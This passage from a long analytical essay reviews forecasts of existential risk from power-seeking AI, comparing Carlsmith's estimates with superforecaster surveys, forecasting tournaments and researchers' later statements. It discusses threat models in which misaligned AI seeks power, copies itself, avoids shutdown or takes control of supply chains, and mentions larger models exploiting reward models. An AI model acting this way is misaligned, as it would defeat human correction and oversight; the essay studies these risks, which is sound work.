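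The gap went the other way in September 2022, when the product of the medians was 0.9% and the median overall estimate was 0.3%. About half of the 21 forecasters gave an overall estimate very close to the product of their own six answers, so most of that gap probably arose because the product of medians can differ from the median of products.

More worryingly, the superforecasters' estimate may be too low because they multiplied the probabilities of many steps. Soares objects that splitting an event up this way biases its probability downwards, an objection critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters about it, including whether their product differed from the estimate they would have given directly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that even his own estimate of 77% was too low for this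 reason, although he had used only three steps and given two of them 95%.

The survey question described two ways the bias could work. People may avoid extreme probabilities even when those are correct. They may also estimate a late step without assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The correction step is especially prone to the second mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that society is equally likely to be competent or careless. A competent society has a 10% chance of letting AI do a trillion dollars of damage and, if that happens, a 5% chance of failing to correct it. For a careless society, the chances are 60% and 50%. A forecaster who averages the two chances of failing to correct it will say 27.5%. But six out of seven societies that suffer the damage are careless, so the answer should be about 44%.

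Some evidence about what persuades sceptics makes this mistake more plausible. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project that brought people worried about AI together with sceptics, including superforecasters. The questions that mattered most to the sceptics tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. A trillion dollars of damage would be such a demonstration. The correction question assumes that this damage has already happened, so anyone who would become much more worried after seeing it should include that worry in their answer. Carlsmith thought he had made a similar mistake when he failed to imagine how frightened he would be once advanced AI was in front of him.

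A few superforecasters gave overall estimates very different from the product of their answers for the six steps. AI Expert 4's answers multiply to about 0.007%, but this person's overall estimate was 5%, roughly 700 times as high. AI Expert 9's multiply to 0.4%, but the overall estimate was 15%. These two may have distrusted the steps, or they may have counted catastrophes that do not follow them, although the survey asked only about those that do. Non-expert 6's overall estimate was 12%, slightly lower than the product of 16%.

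Suppose the direct answer of 1% is right and the product is too low only because of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the whole error lies in the correction step, the estimate for correction failure should be 24% instead of 5%, which is a rough ceiling. If the error is spread evenly over the last three steps, the estimate should be only about 8%. Both are well below Carlsmith's 40%, so the gap between the direct answer and the product does not fully explain the disagreement with him. The direct answer could also be too low. People find it hard to distinguish 1% from 0.2% or 3% when they have no similar cases to count.

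### Correction before the damage and after it

The 21 first-round forecasters disagreed about when correction would happen. Some thought people would almost certainly prevent a trillion-dollar failure but might well lose control if one occurred. Others expected such a failure and then a recovery.

| Forecaster | High-impact failures | Correction failure | Both, if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
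| AI Expert 8 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.00001% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| AI Expert 6 | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| AI Expert 5 | 80% | 12% | 10% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| AI Expert 3 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 26% |

The correction figure alone does not show how pessimistic a forecaster was overall. AI Expert 6 gave correction failure a 50% chance, one of the higher estimates, but gave only a 2% chance that things would get that far. Non-expert 3 put correction failure at just 1%, but saw more than a 50% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if alignment proved hard. The last column accounts for such differences by combining the two steps. On that measure, all 21 forecasters were more optimistic than Carlsmith, including the two who gave correction failure a higher probability than he did.

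The combined figure reflects more than trust in correction. A forecaster might give high-impact failures a low probability because they think misaligned systems will rarely encounter situations that lead them to seek power, or because they expect developers not to deploy such systems. Still, the combined figure makes it unlikely that the group's 5% is only a result of how Carlsmith divided the two steps.

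AI Expert 3 disagreed most with the superforecasters about correction, estimating a 70% chance that it would fail. This reviewer's overall estimate was 7.7%, higher than Carlsmith's original total, but the reviewer declined to make the review public. The two forecasters with the highest overall estimates thought correction failure was less likely than Carlsmith did. AI Expert 9 estimated 15% both overall and for correction failure. Non-expert 6 estimated 12% overall and 20% for correction failure, but was certain that alignment would be hard and that high-impact failures would follow.

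The superforecasters may have relied partly on history. A critic who had discussed AI with a few superforecasters, not necessarily the ones in this project, reported that they mainly argued from general patterns, such as how rarely new technologies have caused extinction. The same reasoning would support a low estimate for correction failure, because societies have recovered from pandemics and financial crashes that cost more than a trillion dollars, and none led to a permanent loss of human control.

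The critic replied that the estimate depends on what advanced AI is compared to, and that it is more like the arrival of a new and smarter species than like another technology. Comparisons with past disasters do seem weakest at the correction step. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but misaligned AI systems with strategic awareness might also learn how humans plan to contain them. However, there is no record of humans encountering a smarter species, so the critic's comparison can't be used to estimate a percentage either.

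The 2070 deadline may also have lowered the figure. The survey asked whether nearly all of humanity would be permanently disempowered by then. If serious failures began in 2065 and people were still losing power five years later, the answer would be no, even though nobody had corrected the failures. Such cases are more likely if advanced AI arrives late, and the group expected AGI fairly late, giving it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

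The group's answer to another extra question suggests that the deadline may matter. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Their figures for 2070 imply a risk of only about 1.3% if APS systems become feasible by then. The longer period could explain much of the difference, but so could the definitions. The group thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070, so it evidently considered AGI a higher bar. Carlsmith accepted that these two probabilities were technically compatible, but he was not sure that the definitions differed enough to justify such a large gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar pattern, in which sceptics and worried participants disagreed less about longer periods.

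### Whether a good forecasting record helps

Superforecasters earned their name by accurately forecasting questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2070, and critics have argued that even superforecasters' record on shorter-term AI questions is poor. In a later online discussion, the critic who preferred the comparison with a new species wrote that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus said many of the professional forecasters they talked to knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

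The first complaint mainly concerns timelines, where the group's 80% was already higher than Carlsmith's 65%. It could still affect the correction estimate, because people who underestimate how capable AI systems will be are also likely to overestimate how easily humans could stop them. The second complaint applies less to the 21 first-round forecasters, who had taken on a long report and a questionnaire that went through its argument step by step, but it may apply more to those who joined later.

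Somebody defending the superforecasters in the same discussion pointed out that such questions depend on regulation, the spread of technologies and technical progress, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. This defence is strongest for the correction step. Superforecasters are good at political questions, and predicting whether governments would ban a technology, shut down data centres or sign a treaty after a disaster is much closer to those than predicting whether training methods will produce misaligned systems. But the correction step also depends on how well a misaligned system could resist, and a good record in politics is little evidence that a forecaster can judge that.

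### Carlsmith's reply in October 2023

Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 with a response. He wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. He gave no new overall estimate and no new figure for correction.

He had three reasons for not going further. The written arguments he had read had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how much to defer to numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

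The last of these depends on how much the superforecasters' numbers surprised Carlsmith. He reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least slightly less worried. But he thought he would have expected lower numbers beforehand, which limits how far he needed to move. Suppose, for example, that someone whose estimate is 10% sees an 80% chance that a group's estimate will be lower, and would rise to 14% if it were higher. If the group's estimate turns out to be lower, they need to fall only to 9%. Carlsmith admitted that he had not written down a prediction before seeing the results.

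He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He concluded from this project and a larger forecasting tournament that superforecasters tend to reach lower estimates than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. He now treated this as evidence, along with the fact that financial markets and academic economists did not seem to think explosive growth from AI was as likely as he did.

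He also saw a weakness in his first reason. He wrote that much of the disagreement may be over how much weight to give each consideration, not over which considerations matter. Skill at weighing them is hard to put into a written argument, and it may be what gives successful forecasters their advantage. If so, he could have good reason to move towards their numbers even if he found nothing new in their reviews.

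Carlsmith was least willing to defer to the superforecasters on the last step, whether disempowerment by AI would be a catastrophe, because he considered it largely an ethical question. That is not a reason to discount their estimate for the correction step, which depends on what people and AI systems would do.

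## 2022 to 2025: forecasting tournaments test whether debate and new evidence change minds

The larger tournament that Carlsmith mentioned in his reply was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether people with opposing views about global disasters could persuade each other. Participants made new estimates of how likely AI is to kill very large numbers of people, but none estimated the probability of the correction step. The forecasts are still useful here because participants had months to argue and could change their answers.

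The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts about biological disasters, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and submitted forecasts again.

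The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points by predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Two of the questions were about deaths caused by AI, one about a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years and the other about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the final medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts.

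| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap also appears in their estimates for catastrophe, where the experts' median is between five and six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is roughly 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts.

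The 18% is not the superforecasters' probability that correction fails. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, which is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage. If AI systems did two trillion dollars of damage and people then brought them under control, the tournament would count no catastrophe. Forecasters who trusted people to correct AI would therefore show it mainly by giving catastrophe a low probability. That can't be separated from doubt about whether AI will be dangerous to begin with. The questions also covered deaths from people misusing AI, which Carlsmith's six steps leave out.

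Expecting AGI to arrive late explains little of the superforecasters' optimism. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200. The experts raised their median for 2100 from 2% to 6%.

### Survival without control

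Many of the participants' arguments for low numbers were about how hard it is to kill everyone. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written reasoning, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Others thought an AI would have no reason to hunt down isolated tribes, in places like Papua New Guinea, that posed no threat to it. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they have little to do with whether humanity would correct power-seeking AI. People could survive in the desert for centuries after AI systems had taken over everything else, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, give extinction 0.4% and permanent disempowerment a much higher figure.

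Other arguments did concern correction. One team reasoned that a hostile AI would need to gain control of mining, chip supply chains and robot factories, and that the United States, Russia, China and other military powers would try to stop it from doing so. Some participants expected regulation to reduce the risk, or expected people to see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems. Those who disagreed thought people would hand over such systems anyway because it would be more efficient. They also argued that if AI improved very suddenly, humans would get only a few attempts at making it safe and would struggle to stay in control. Both sides discussed many of the same issues that Aschenbrenner and Soares had discussed a year earlier, but the tournament's questions did not let them put a number on this part of their disagreement.

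### How seriously people debated

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reported that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

How much we can learn from this about the arguments depends on whether participants engaged with them, and their accounts conflict. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few central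 ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causes, whom he pointed to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation.

Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views. An expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by raising points they had not considered and correcting misreadings of the questions, though the overall effect was small. One participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity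 could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Someone else thought the best discussions came late, but others recalled that by then people had been taking part for months and no longer had to post on the forum.

All of these accounts could be accurate, because the participants worked in separate groups and saw little of the other groups. The accounts suggest that the quality of debate varied a great deal, so the lack of movement is fairly weak evidence that good arguments could not have changed people's minds.

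The estimates also partly depended on Carlsmith's. The background material for the questions mentioned his figure, and one participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had used his method with their own numbers. Another, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many people had treated Carlsmith's estimate and a similar one as the pessimistic end of the range and had not wanted to go higher.

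The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, the institute asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, the lowest he could bring himself to believe. He deferred to the forecasters' records, since the arguments he had seen from them did not impress him. Like Carlsmith, who moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, he revised his estimate without changing his view of how humanity would respond to dangerous AI.

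### The 14% beside Carlsmith's name

Hadshar's post also compares the tournament's results with earlier estimates. In the row for AI killing more than 10% of people, its table lists "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%". A reader who remembers Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, and has heard that he later raised it above 10%, could easily mistake this for his newest overall estimate.

According to the footnote, the figure is the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise, including his uncertainty about the first three. It therefore matches the product of his first four estimates in 2021, which is the chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, before he considers whether humanity would correct the problem. Hadshar's table lists Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% separately, in the rows for extinction.

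Neither number fits its row well. An event could do a trillion dollars of damage without killing anyone, let alone 800 million people. The 5% is for existential catastrophe, as another footnote says, so it includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. It was also out of date, because Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate in May 2022, a month before the tournament began.

The mismatch makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Comparing the 14% with the superforecasters' 2.13% makes it look as if Carlsmith thought an AI disaster was more than six times as likely as they did. Good Judgment's superforecasters, who answered his actual questions, had put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at about 10%, much closer to his estimate.

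Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a similar mistake in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He recalls the tournament's figures for AI extinction as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause, which he had given correctly earlier in the interview. The medians for AI alone were 3% and 0.38%.

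### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to find out why the tournament had changed so few minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where and why. The sceptical group was nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group was eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

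Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

These are revisions to the probability of catastrophe, not to the probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI. The definition of catastrophe was also much narrower than Carlsmith's. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. It would exclude a world in which AI systems ran a thriving economy and ten million people survived without any say in it.

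Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with each other. Participants had put in many hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well. However, a reader of the institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics had left out the worried group's opening argument when summarising its position. That argument was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. It is partly about correction, since success is less likely if people have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and also keep dangerous systems out of use for good.

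The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group compared AI to a smarter species and pointed to the large mammals that humans drove extinct on most continents. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main drivers of the disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond to the danger. Only the last is directly about society's response, but how soon AI surpasses humans and how hard it would find killing everyone also affect how much time and opportunity people have to respond.

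Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, to a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

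The sceptics expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually, although some participants would not have considered that bad. Their 0.12% therefore cannot reflect only confidence that people will keep AI under control. Much of their optimism about this century seems to come from expecting slow change. Slow change helps with correction, but a person could expect it without thinking highly of governments or companies.

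### What would have changed their minds

The project asked participants to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research. Another, which Karger mentions in the interview, was whether major powers would go to war for at least a year, since a war could set off a rush to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of power-seeking.

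Both groups' views depended partly on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. The worried group would become less worried if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

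Even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, narrowing it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. By the sceptics' own forecasts, an alarming finding by METR would multiply their 0.1% estimate by ten, while its absence would lower it only to about 0.09%. The 5% figure averages over both outcomes, and the sceptics thought the alarming one very unlikely.

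If people in power share the sceptics' preference for demonstrations over theory, they may not take strong corrective action on AI until there is a warning shot. Waiting works well if AI systems show dangerous behaviour while they are still easy to contain, but badly if, as Soares argued, the range between harmless and unstoppable is very narrow.

People who give low estimates may still support substantial action, however. One sceptic called a 1% risk high. Another thought policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. In the earlier tournament, Hadshar and the institute asked superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among global risks, and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

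Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its peers became more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when trusted people change their minds, it suggests they have seen surprising new information. Learning from peers this way is reasonable, but it means several people may revise their estimates because of a single piece of evidence, so a series of rising or falling estimates within one community is weaker evidence than the same series among strangers.

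### Why three participants became less worried

Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six attributed the change to the greater attention policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Many participants, including these three, did not credit the arguments they heard in the project.

These three people lowered their estimates because of how others had reacted to GPT-4, which is some of the clearest evidence in these studies about trust in humanity's response. GPT-4 was, if anything, a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, which would normally raise an estimate. Public attention does not make AI systems less capable, so the three must have thought it made people more likely to regulate AI, pay for safety research or hold back dangerous systems. Carlsmith had noticed the same reaction that spring and found it reassuring,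 but he did not change his number because of it.

The evidence supports only a limited conclusion about the correction step, because early attention may help mainly by preventing a trillion dollars of damage in the first place. The invented competent and careless societies from the discussion of the multiple-stage fallacy illustrate this. Suppose each kind of society keeps its chances of damage and of failed correction, but the reaction to GPT-4 raises someone's probability that society is competent from 50% to 70%.

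| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damage happens | 35% | 25% |
| Correction fails, if damage happens | 44% | 37% |
| Both | 15% | 9% |

The total falls by more than a third, but the probability that correction fails falls by only about a seventh. If a society suffers the damage despite all the attention, it is probably one of the careless ones. So the three participants could have become considerably more hopeful overall while remaining almost as pessimistic about a world already in serious trouble.

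This was also the reasoning of only three people, all from a group chosen for being worried, and it rested on their first impression of events that had just happened. If attention faded or led to no effective measures, the same reasoning would justify raising their estimates again.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each forecast separately. These covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them and published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

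Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
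| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This counts somewhat in favour of the experts, but it rests on only four results, all driven by the same burst of progress. The superforecasters did better on some other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for instance, but the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

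The more accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried about AI. The institute compared participants' scores on the settled questions with their forecasts of long-term disasters, and all the correlations were close to zero and statistically insignificant.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, are a poor reason to prefer the lower estimates of AI risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters did give a lower median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, at 0.088% compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict one another, which may just reflect how often they talk, and actual outcomes have since shown no link between accuracy and lower estimates.

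Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering reason why the worried participants held firm. People look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. This would fit how these participants forecast: they gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. The explanation may be partly right, but the same pattern would appear if the disagreement were mainly about misalignment and correction, which will matter most once AI is far more powerful. Two people can agree about AI test scores in 2025 and still disagree about whether governments could shut down a system that resists.

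None of the four AI results directly tests that disagreement, but they suggest that people may have less time to respond than most superforecasters assumed. Carlsmith regarded time as one of the main things correction depends on. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question about METR, due by the same year, is more relevant to the correction step, because a system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is much harder to stop. But it doesn't cover what people would do if they learned that such a system existed.

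## 2023 onwards: how individual researchers changed their estimates after ChatGPT and GPT-4

Carlsmith's first reviewers estimated the probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI, which the tournament's participants were not asked to do. A second estimate from any of these reviewers would show whether newer AI systems had made that person more or less confident that humanity would succeed. Five of them have returned to the subject, but their later statements are hard to compare with their original estimates.

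| Reviewer | First overall estimate for 2070 | Later statement | Same question? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% (2021) | About 5% within 20 years (after GPT-4) | No, a shorter period and no fixed steps | None for the difference |
| Soares | Above 77% (2021) | Everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods (2025) | No, it assumes that someone builds it | Not presented as a change |
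| Kokotajlo | 65% (2021) | New forecast of when AI will automate coding (2026) | No, timelines only | More forecasting methods |
| Lifland | 30% (2022) | The same forecast, written jointly (2026) | No, timelines only | More forecasting methods |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% (2021) | His old number was "too generous" | Yes, but he gave no new number | Weak arguments for the danger |

None of these statements includes a new probability that correction would fail. Carlsmith's table still lists Nanda's original estimate of 64% and Garfinkel's of 30%.

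### The first reviewers' later statements

In his review dated 10 August 2021, Aschenbrenner put the overall risk by 2070 at 0.5%, counting only catastrophes that follow Carlsmith's six steps. After the release of GPT-4, he put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay for his blog For Our Posterity. The second figure is about ten times as high, but it is a new estimate rather than a revision because it was not limited to Carlsmith's six steps. He did not mention the earlier figure in the essay.

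Aschenbrenner must have changed at least two of his 2021 answers or had a wider range of catastrophes in mind, because no single change could account for the difference. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and kept his other answers, his total would have been about 2%. If he had instead become certain only that correction would fail, it would have been 2.6%.

He explained why he was worried about alignment research. A couple of years earlier, he had assumed that plenty of people were working on AI safety. After seeing the field up close, he thought it had about 300 researchers, compared with at least 100,000 in machine learning as a whole, and that only about seven people at OpenAI were working on how to align superhuman systems.

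Aschenbrenner argued that people would soon struggle to notice the problems in AI systems' work, which they must do before they can correct them. He imagined asking a future GPT-7 to help run a business and getting a plan with so many steps and so much code that nobody could tell whether the plan broke the law. He also found it plausible that AI systems able to do AI research would go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, unless regulation or coordination slowed them down. In 2021 he had named an explosive jump of this kind as one of only two routes to catastrophe.

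However, he expected society to react strongly. He compared warning people about AI to warning them about Covid-19 in February 2020, when almost nobody seemed to care. Within weeks, Americans were locking down. He admitted the response was late and imperfect, but its intensity had surprised him. The comparison is a good reason to expect a fast reaction to a danger people can see, but it is less reassuring about the GPT-7 example, in which nobody knows that anything has gone wrong.

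Soares's later position also sounds more extreme than his original estimate of 77%, but it is not evidence that he has become more pessimistic. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to one of the book's critics, stresses that the book's thesis is about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. Soares's original estimate had allowed for a 15% chance that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070. Without that allowance, his 2021 answers already implied a 90% chance of catastrophe.

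Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and Lifland also writes for it. In August 2026 the group updated its timelines, using more methods to forecast when AI will automate coding. Such an update hardly changes the probability of the six-step argument's first premise, because moving the expected arrival of advanced AI from, say, 2031 to 2029 has little effect on whether it arrives by the premise's deadline of 2070. Even certainty that it will arrive by then would raise the product of Lifland's 2022 answers only from 30% to 46%. An earlier arrival matters more for correction, which takes time, but forecasts of the date don't measure that effect.

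In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), Lifland gave 30% for catastrophes that go through all six steps and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. Both figures come from this original review, though a reader could mistake the second for a later increase.

In 2021 Kokotajlo expected civilisation's response to be inadequate. In August 2026 Lifland and several colleagues proposed rules for slowing American AI development, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. Both men evidently think a better response is worth working for, and some politicians are willing to listen. But they may not expect the response to succeed, since people also propose measures they think governments will probably reject.

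### Why some people on the forums became less worried

People who had never filled in Carlsmith's questionnaire sometimes explained their changes of mind more fully. In a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter, who gave no separate figure for correction, reported lowering their overall estimate from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had caused governments to take AI seriously. Three participants in the adversarial collaboration had given much the same reason that spring.

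GPT-4's abilities were mostly what the commenter had expected, apart from its handling of images as well as text, so their timelines stayed the same. They were surprised by how much the model surprised governments. They also became more worried about people misusing AI over the next five years and less worried about misalignment in that period, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own accord. They expected developers to make the models better at acting as agents within a generation or two.

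The commenter was about to join the British government's AI Safety Institute, which gave them a close view of its response but also a personal reason to think it worthwhile. They still warned that governments needed to build expertise in testing AI well before misaligned systems became an imminent threat, because starting then might be too late.

Another commenter's estimate fell because ideas about AI risk that had once seemed eccentric had entered ordinary political debate. The support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had also removed a fear that those who worried about AI were cranks. But the commenter called the fall moderate rather than massive, because powerful AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner.

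The same person had become more hopeful about alignment after seeing how reasonably ChatGPT behaved. Its developers had trained it using people's ratings of its answers. A follow-up in the discussion was somewhat less hopeful, quoting a former DeepMind employee who had worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini models. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, and the employee said larger AI models were better at exploiting that second model's mistakes. The developers had to keep collecting new ratings to prevent this. ChatGPT's good behaviour may therefore have taken a lot of work that users never saw.

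The second commenter had also learned that public attention is hard to turn into useful action. They had been about 90% in favour of a six-month pause in AI development, mostly to draw people's attention. After following a debate about pauses, they thought making one work would be much harder than they had expected. Campaigners have to start years in advance and cannot choose exactly when a pause begins. A badly timed pause could let other developers catch up with the leader, leaving it less time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. A pause with no end date might also be hard to lift if another developer was about to overtake.

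These people chose to write on a forum where AI risk is a central subject, and people whose estimates hadn't changed had less reason to post. The reasons they give are useful, but their accounts cannot show how most researchers reacted to GPT-4.

Forum estimates have also gone up. In August 2026, Robins reported in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that their overall estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. By the rule that Carlsmith described, a person at 3.38% should give themselves at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%. So either Robins's view of AI changed in a fairly unexpected way or the first estimate was too low. The decimal places don't mean that either estimate is precise.

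### What people expected to change their minds

In autumn 2023, a writer who had skimmed Carlsmith's essay on predictable changes of mind tried to apply it in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*. The writer, who called the piece unfinished and speculative, listed developments they expected by the end of 2024 and set out how to react to surprises.

The author gave a 70% chance to major American government action on AI, and expected it to be helpful or neutral. They thought news about regulation was unlikely to change their overall estimate much, because they had already allowed for it. The first forum commenter had not foreseen governments' interest, and so lowered their estimate. People can reasonably react differently to the same new law, depending on how much of it they expected.

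The author thought the most important news would be about how seriously AI companies took the danger and how well alignment research went. The author would become considerably more worried if a less careful company than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic took the lead, and a little less worried if AI agents were still as unreliable at the end of 2024 as they had been in 2023.

They also gave about a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack would kill hundreds of people or cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage by the end of 2024. They called this a medium warning shot, though it would involve people misusing AI rather than an AI system seeking power. Such an attack would make them expect powerful AI sooner, but its effect on their overall estimate was "unclear" and would depend on how the world reacted.

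### How one event can push an estimate both ways

A system like GPT-4 can push these estimates up or down. It can show that AI is improving faster than a researcher thought, which makes APS systems more likely by a given date and leaves less time for correction. But the alarm it causes may also make correction more likely to succeed.

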